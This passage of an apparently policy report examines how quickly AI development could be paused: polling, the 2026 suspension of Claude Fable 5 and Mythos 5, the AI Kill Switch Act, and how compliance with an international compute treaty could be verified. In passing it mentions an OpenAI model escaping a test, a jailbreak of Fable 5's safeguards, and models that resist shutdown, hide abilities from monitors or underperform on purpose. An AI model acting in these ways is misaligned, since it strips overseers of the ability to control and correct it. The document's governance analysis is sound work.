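Even if the share of people who think AI is moving too fast is stable, those people may have started to care more about the issue, which these polls did not measure. The polls also differ on which age group is most worried. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls used different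 questions and different kinds of samples. AP-NORC draws people at random, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join.

### How wording changes the answer

Support for a pause or a ban depends heavily on what pollsters offer as the alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* contains one of the most neutral questions. Verasight told 1,509 US adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. Mentioning experts may have raised support slightly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

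| Proposal | Pollster and date | In favor | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause until stronger regulations exist | Verasight, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| Immediate pause until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 64% | – |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, *or* no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 17% |
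| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, *or* mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | 66% |

The last three rows show responses from the same voters on the same two days. Support for a temporary ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The standards would have required companies to prevent their models from helping make biological weapons or escaping human control.

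Of these results, the 82 percent comes closest to measuring support for a ban on superintelligence, but it may overstate that support. Since 82 percent agreed with the statement and 66 percent preferred standards to a ban, at least 48 percent gave both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But many of these people may have agreed with the general principle without wanting to stop anything soon. The pollsters also offered no alternative to the statement, and people tend to agree with statements read to them.

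The same thing happened with local data centers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred banning them to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to allowing them with safety, transparency and worker-protection rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, likewise found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. A conditional restriction might do better than an immediate ban in such a choice because it could be one of the mandatory rules, but nobody seems to have offered voters that option.

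In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development, even when the alternative was moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Competition with China is President Trump's main argument against a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

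These results show that most people rank safety above the race with China when the two seem compatible. They are much weaker evidence of how people would view a pause that would give China the lead. "Careful" development sounds as if it has no downside, and people in the AP-NORC poll could rate every goal as very important without choosing between them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, so a campaign that stressed China could turn an issue with broad agreement into a partisan one.

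Support also seems lower for international measures than for domestic ones. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent favored coordinating AI standards internationally and 26 percent opposed it, while 71 percent favored mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it. The coordination question was about allies, who are easier partners than China.

### How much the issue matters to voters

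AI was not among the leading issues for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues. A few days earlier, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

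Polls that ask only about AI can make the issue look more decisive for voters than it is. In a collection of polls by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI, but a voter who gives that answer may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June, but that answer is as much a forecast about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

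Voters who do care would have trouble deciding which party to reward. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. A party could gain from taking up the issue, but neither yet risks losing many voters by ignoring it.

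Campaigners may draw more attention to distant dangers from AI by connecting them to problems people already notice. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most effective sequence started with jobs, data centers, harm to children, and privacy, then moved on to the Hugging Face incident and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and they measure immediate reactions, not whether those reactions last. Voters who come to the issue through jobs might also prefer help for workers to a limit on training AI models.

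### What nobody has asked about conditional restrictions

No published survey experiment appears to have tested support for a conditional or reciprocal AI restriction. Nearly all the questions above about pauses and bans, like the Statement on Superintelligence, describe a limit that would start now and end later. People may find it easier to agree in advance to a conditional restriction than to one that starts immediately.

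Experiments on climate policy offer mixed evidence on whether public support depends on other countries acting too. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States climate agreements with randomly varied features. Support was higher when more countries took part and lower when the agreement cost households more. But in 2014 Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported on surveys in the United States and 25 other countries. Few people wanted their country to limit fossil fuels only if others did the same, and punishing countries that polluted was more popular. Reciprocity may matter more for AI, because a country that stops alone could lose a race, while one that cuts emissions alone still helps the climate.

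An experiment on AI would have to vary at least these features at random:

- the trigger, such as a failed safety test, an accident that kills people or an official's judgment;
- what China does, such as nothing, promising to stop or stopping under inspection;
- the cost, such as later medical advances, lower share prices or no stated cost;
- how the restriction ends, such as on a fixed date or after a successful safety test.

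Detecting a five-point difference between two versions of a feature would take about 1,600 people per version under ordinary statistical assumptions. A feature with three versions would therefore need about 4,700 people, more than twice the AP-NORC sample, though the same people could test all the features at once. The researchers should also survey the same people again some weeks later and describe a case in which the trigger has been met, a company disputes the evidence and a halt would eliminate jobs. It is easy to support a restriction that may never apply, and the later answers would show how much of that support remains in a case where it does.

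Without such evidence, large majorities in current polls are a poor guide to how soon a law could pass. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters told YouGov that they preferred to slow AI development, and in March 2026, 66 percent of Americans told Ipsos that it needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen. Congress passed no law to slow it in that period. A disaster might make AI a priority for voters, but if opinion then followed the pattern after Sandy Hook and Uvalde, most of the extra support would be gone within four to ten months. Congress could pass an already drafted bill in that time, but it could not expect the public to stay alarmed through two years of drafting a law, setting up an agency and developing the tests.

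## How long does it take to create the legal power to halt AI development?

In June 2026 the US government took two of the most capable AI models off the market in one evening, using export rules that predate them. Creating a power specifically for AI has taken much longer. California took almost 23 months to go from its first bill on frontier models to a law in force, and that law contains no power to halt anything. The EU took more than five years to gain the power to make a company withdraw a model. The American order and the EU power both concern access to finished models, and probably neither could stop a training run.

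### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

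At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both were unavailable worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

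The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, with which it can privately notify a company that it now needs a license for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

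The legal basis was weak in several places, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Export law controls the "release" of technology, but a customer who uses Fable 5 never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

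The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules don't cover compiled software, which a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the models had been offline since the first night, so the order worked whether or not it was lawful.

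Ending the suspension took much longer than starting it. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter allowing this also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

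The two sides never agreed on whether the danger was real. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Both accounts are self-interested, and there was no agreed test to settle the dispute. Anthropic wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" when someone defeats a model's safeguards.

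The order did not require Anthropic to stop training new models. It may have slowed the company's research by shutting out foreign employees, but Rozenshtein points out that those employees could include the people needed to fix the fault.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The US government delayed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without using any legal power. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them.

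CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that the general release would be on July 9, which was 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything: "No such permission is required or granted". A June 2 executive order had set up voluntary testing for up to 30 days before a release and ruled out mandatory licensing.

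OpenAI had good reason to agree, since the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". OpenAI said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default.

An informal request is attractive in an emergency because it needs no preparation, but it is a poor basis for a longer halt. OpenAI gave up two weeks of sales and expected to launch soon. A company asked to stop training for a year, with no published criteria for resuming, would have far more reason to refuse and go to court.

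### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds serious grounds for concern about a Europe-wide risk, it can tell the provider to reduce that risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

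The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the rules for these models in 2023, after ChatGPT made them famous. That November, France, Germany and Italy still wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Developers' duties began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026.

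That is five years and three months after the proposal, and a little over three years after the European Parliament voted for rules on these models in June 2023. Two of those years came after the Act became law, because the drafters gave companies and the Commission time to prepare. A legislature in a hurry could shorten that preparation period.

The AI Act also excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research could argue that the Commission had no model on the market to withdraw.

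### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, so work on the bill had begun before the disclosure.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main parts. One would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules on this within 90 days, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other part would let the Secretary order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds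 of incident would count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

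A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order. It could also appeal to a federal court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This is a conditional power with a trigger, but it would come into play late because an incident must already have happened. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or economic damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act on an early sign. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, longer than the UK government took to close the pubs or EU ministers took to admit Ukrainian refugees. Unless the government found out some other way, most of the time needed to activate the power could pass before the Secretary heard about the incident.

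The Kill Switch Act would also miss some of the most important models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, but only if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition might exempt a new model for its first year on sale, although the Secretary could revise the definitions by rule. Incidents during structured testing would not count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

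The actions listed in the bill concern running a model and giving people access to it. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to order a company to stop training a successor. But the company would have a strong argument that Congress had not authorized such an order.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January, when it would otherwise lapse and he would have to introduce it again. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a separate kill switch bill in September, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators from both parties might not even introduce a joint AI safety bill before the election.

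A dispute about state law could delay a kill switch even if most legislators favored one. A rival House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. Lieu accepts federal rules that set a minimum for the states, but not a maximum. On November 19, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed a version closer to Lieu's position, but had not published the bill text by the end of the month.

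### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much broader bill on September 23. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

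Under the Kill Switch Act, a slow agency would leave companies without a shutdown requirement. A slow department would instead prolong the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, so developers would want the department to finish its rules quickly. The pause solves the problem of a restriction arriving too late, but understaffing at the department could make it last for years when it was meant to be temporary. Opponents could also extend the pause by suing over the rules, though only companies that gain from a halt would want to.

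The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Read broadly, that category could include models already on sale.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and its prospects looked poor. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly a day earlier that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports the Kill Switch Act, said it preferred a more measured approach, though it praised the sponsors.

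### How long rules and agencies take

The Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for its first rules, which would be very fast by federal standards. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 significant rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. The fastest took one year, about four times as long as the bill allows, and the slowest took nearly 14 years. GAO picked these rules as case studies, so their average is not a forecast for AI. In 2012 GAO found that safety standards from the federal workplace regulator took more than seven years on average.

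Agencies can issue rules faster if they skip the usual public comment. GAO found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, often by claiming good cause. The Kill Switch Act doesn't waive public comment, but the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does for urgent security rules. The TSA can issue those rules at once, subject to later review by an oversight board.

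The TSA also shows how fast the US government can build an agency when it is frightened. President Bush signed the law creating it on November 19, 2001, 69 days after the attacks of September 11. The law gave the TSA a year to put federal staff in charge of passenger screening at nearly all commercial airports, and the TSA met the deadline by hiring tens of thousands of people. The Department of Homeland Security took longer. Bush initially resisted creating a department and proposed one only in June 2002. Congress passed the law that November, and most of the department's 22 component agencies moved into it on March 1, 2003. GAO then put the merger on its list of high-risk programs, and parts of it were still listed 20 years later.

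Britain built a testing body for AI without passing any law. The government announced £100 million for a taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute published its first model test results in May 2024, 13 months after the funding announcement. It could recruit quickly because it had money, support from the prime minister and the freedom to pay more than the civil service usually does. But it depended on developers for access to their models and could not order them to do anything.

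California took longer and ended up with a weaker law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers, before training the most expensive models, to have a way to shut them down fully. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reports but drops the shutdown requirement.

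| Case | Starting point | Law | In operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU power over general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 2021 | In force August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California law on frontier models | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Attacks, September 2001 | November 2002 | March 2003 | 1 year 6 months |
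| US airport screening by the TSA | Attacks, September 2001 | November 2001 | November 2002 | 1 year 2 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Funding, April 2023 | None | First published tests, May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |

The two American security cases are close to the fastest that a large new institution can be expected to form, because they followed an attack that killed almost 3,000 people. Staffing was also easier than it would be for an AI regulator. Airport screening was an existing trade, and the TSA could hire people and train them within weeks, while an AI regulator would be competing with the companies it regulates for a small number of researchers.

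### Issuing an order, judging the condition and checking compliance

The AI Futures Project's claim that the US government could pace AI development with "little setup time" applies to domestic pacing in general. The group would introduce several measures in sequence, and each needs a different kind of inspector. It would start with the simplest, a pause, then move to either minimum shares of compute or a rule that only older models may assist AI research, and finally to a ceiling on risk.

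| Option | How inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving outside customers | Confirm that no compute goes to training or research |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Auditors with the access of a privileged employee, plus publication of the safety work |
| Only older models for AI research | Auditors read what newer models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research |
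| Risk ceiling | Several outside assessors make estimates, which the government averages |

Events in June 2026 partly support the claim about setup time. Anthropic obeyed a government order within hours, without any new agency or inspection. But compliance was easy to check, because anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was offline. Under a pause, customers would keep their access, so inspectors would have to confirm that the data centers were only serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either would let them improve their models while appearing only to serve customers.

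The pause also needs a legal basis. Export controls apply to foreign access and don't obviously let the government tell an American company what it may train in its own data center. If the president had to ask Congress for that authority, the pause would be quick to set up only after Congress had granted it.

The compute shares would need a trial period. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the minimum for safety research at about 5 percent of compute at first, so that little is lost if it is wasted, and raising it to 25 percent once inspectors could tell that the rule was producing safety research. To adjust the shares, the government would also need reliable measurements of what unreleased models can do, and ways to catch companies that make a model perform badly on purpose.

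A risk ceiling would require the most judgment. In an illustration with invented numbers from the AI Futures Project, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and think regulation could cut it to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Divided among three companies over the most dangerous period, that risk works out at roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group concedes that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and warns that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applied equally to everyone.

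That worry had already come up over Fable 5. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The decision would have been easier to defend if a published standard and a somewhat independent testing agency had existed before June 12.

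## How long would an agreement between countries take to negotiate and verify?

A government that halts its own AI companies will want to know that its rivals have stopped too. The quickest way to verify this is to send inspectors to count chips and watch data centers, which might take one or two years to set up once governments were determined to do it. Using chips that report on their own activity would require fewer inspectors but would probably take five to eight years. Negotiating the terms would take additional time. Earlier arms control treaties took anywhere from under three years to more than a decade to negotiate.

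### Finding the chips

If the United States and China agreed on a joint compute cap, each would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether researchers are improving AI methods in secret.

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development and has produced much of the research on how to verify one.

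New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, counts fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced kinds. Chips already in use are harder to track because there were millions by late 2024, and the two researchers knew of no central record of who owned them. They would still rather trace chips through sales records than search for hidden data centers, because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites, and a small data center full of AI chips looks much like any other from outside.

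MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but few individuals.

### Seeing what the chips do

Under a cap, most chips would keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. One way is to limit communication between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer customers' questions barely need to communicate outside a small group. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between them, then check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. The limits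 might slow permitted work such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow links could make them ineffective.

The operator could also log everything its chips do and let inspectors rerun small samples of the work. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. But the samples contain some of a country's most sensitive secrets, so the inspectors would need a data center that both countries trust not to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what a cluster does without relying on a chip that both countries trust, but it doesn't address undeclared chips.

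Inspectors could also monitor power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place:

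| Method | What it checks | Time | Needs new AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Location | Under 1 year | No |
| Inspectors count chips in data centers | Location | Under 1 year | No |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center | Location | Under 2 years | No |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | Use | 1–2 years | No |
| Inspectors read developers' code | Use | 1–2 years | No |
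| Repeating samples of logged work | Use | 1–5 years | Perhaps |
| A data center that both sides trust | Use | 1–6 years | Perhaps |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer distant servers | Location | 2–4 years | Perhaps |
| Tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | Both | 2–5 years | Not necessarily |
| Network limits built into the chips | Use | 3–5 years | Yes |

These low-confidence figures assume political will like that after September 11, 2001, and that governments can easily find thousands of people to do the work. The two researchers call their assumptions very optimistic. Better AI tools may have shortened the design work since they made the estimates in 2024, but probably not the time needed to manufacture chips or negotiate access to a rival's data centers.

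The table suggests that governments can save years by allowing more access. Every option in it that takes less than two years involves foreign inspectors in data centers, foreigners reviewing code, or an honestly kept register. A government that refuses all three has to wait for better hardware.

### Why new chips take longest

A chip that reports its own location or workload has to resist tampering by the government that owns it. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another chip's reports appear to come from it. Today's chips probably could not withstand tampering by a state that has them in its own laboratory. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure design to take at least two years, including time for each side to make sure the other has not built in a hidden weakness.

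Factories then have to make the new chips in large numbers. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Fast growth in computing power shortens the second stage less than it might seem. If the world's total doubles every six months, chips made before the change account for only a quarter of it after one year and a sixteenth after two. But those chips have as much computing power as the whole world had on the day of the change. A government that kept enough of them could use them to cheat, so inspectors would have to find them too. A cap on chip production would make this problem worse, since the old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer.

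A separate security processor could avoid much of the delay. Technicians would seal it in a box with an existing AI chip, and the box would destroy the chip if someone forced it open. The processor can be slow and simple, so Scher and Thiergart think a version that only reports location might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would need to reach every chip once.

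Ansari adds that delay could weaken chip controls, which work because a few companies dominate manufacturing. That concentration may fade in about the time the hardware takes to develop. The methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

### Checking for secret research

A compute cap does not stop people from finding better training methods, so a lasting halt would have to restrict some research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Clusters that small fall below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find them all.

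A secret project would become easier to detect as it progressed. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so its researchers would eventually need more chips to test theirs. They would also need rare skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, few enough for governments to track many of them. He suggests 28 methods, including interviews, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and permanent auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors who have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

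Automation could make checks on AI research harder. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it, and a government can copy its AI researchers. Monitoring AI researchers would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring human ones, but inspectors could do it only if they knew where the AI systems were running. In his 2025 talk, Scher called research checks one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. An agreement would probably have to survive some undetected research, so it would need to leave enough time to react after a violation is discovered.

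### Why a pause has a clock

Gan's model of two paused countries shows how that time could shrink even if both keep their promises. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas, which at first provides 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap. With its own research running at a constant speed, it catches up after this many months:

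T = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower takes 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9. The leader then has 12 months to notice and respond, twice its apparent lead.

In the full model, a country's own research also speeds up, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that begins cheating in the second year starts with the same models as one that cheats from the first day, but has far more compute to improve them with.

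A shorter window requires better monitoring, and at some point neither country will pay for it. In Gan's example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of being caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

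With a 12-month window, monitoring that would expose a cheater after 31 months on average is enough to reach 32 percent. A shorter window requires faster monitoring, which costs more. In the example, the fastest monitoring that both countries would pay for takes 18 months on average to expose a cheater.

| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average detection time needed to deter it | Would both countries pay? |
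|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | No |

The follower's catch-up time passes the limit of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the agreement's benefits no longer make up for its drawbacks, even though nobody has broken it and the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

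Gan chose the values and monitoring costs to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If responding to a violation took two months, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. The standard of deterrence is also low, at a 32 percent chance of being caught, and a government that fears extinction might not accept a 68 percent chance that a violator gets away with it.

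The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, so a pause on training would last longer if it came with a limit on new chips. This matters for plans with long pauses, such as the AI Futures Project scenario to which Gan applies the model. In that scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Cheaper monitoring would help, as would a shared safety program, which in the model extends the agreement to month 25.5 by making it more valuable to both sides.

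### Setting the limit early enough

An AI agreement could borrow the idea of *breakout time* from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited uranium and centrifuges. Breakout time is how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. It has to be longer than the time needed to detect the violation, agree that it happened and stop it.

This is harder with AI than with uranium, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. In Gan's scenario, getting from AI that automates programming work to AI that surpasses human experts takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A limit at the halfway point would therefore give other countries three months to stop a violator with the leader's resources, compared with 18 months for a limit at the starting point.

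With a low limit, people give up the benefits of more models, and developers might even have to withdraw some existing ones. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22, although the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24. MIRI also argues more broadly for stopping before any trigger is met. Governments could allow more capable models if they also allowed fewer chips, because a violator would then progress more slowly. Nobody can yet measure breakout time for AI well, so negotiators would have to aim for a much longer breakout time than they expected to need.

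The response also has to be quick. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country accused of a violation has up to 10 days to reply to a request for clarification. MIRI's draft allows five days and suggests even this may be too long.

### An agreement in stages

Few people expect the United States and China to sign a complete treaty at once. MIRI's draft includes a possible sequence, which it presents as an illustration and not a recommendation:

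1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, for example against using AI to attack power grids. Both countries start tracking chips and funding research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centers, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the actual limits and test the inspections on each other.
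4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it, with safeguards.

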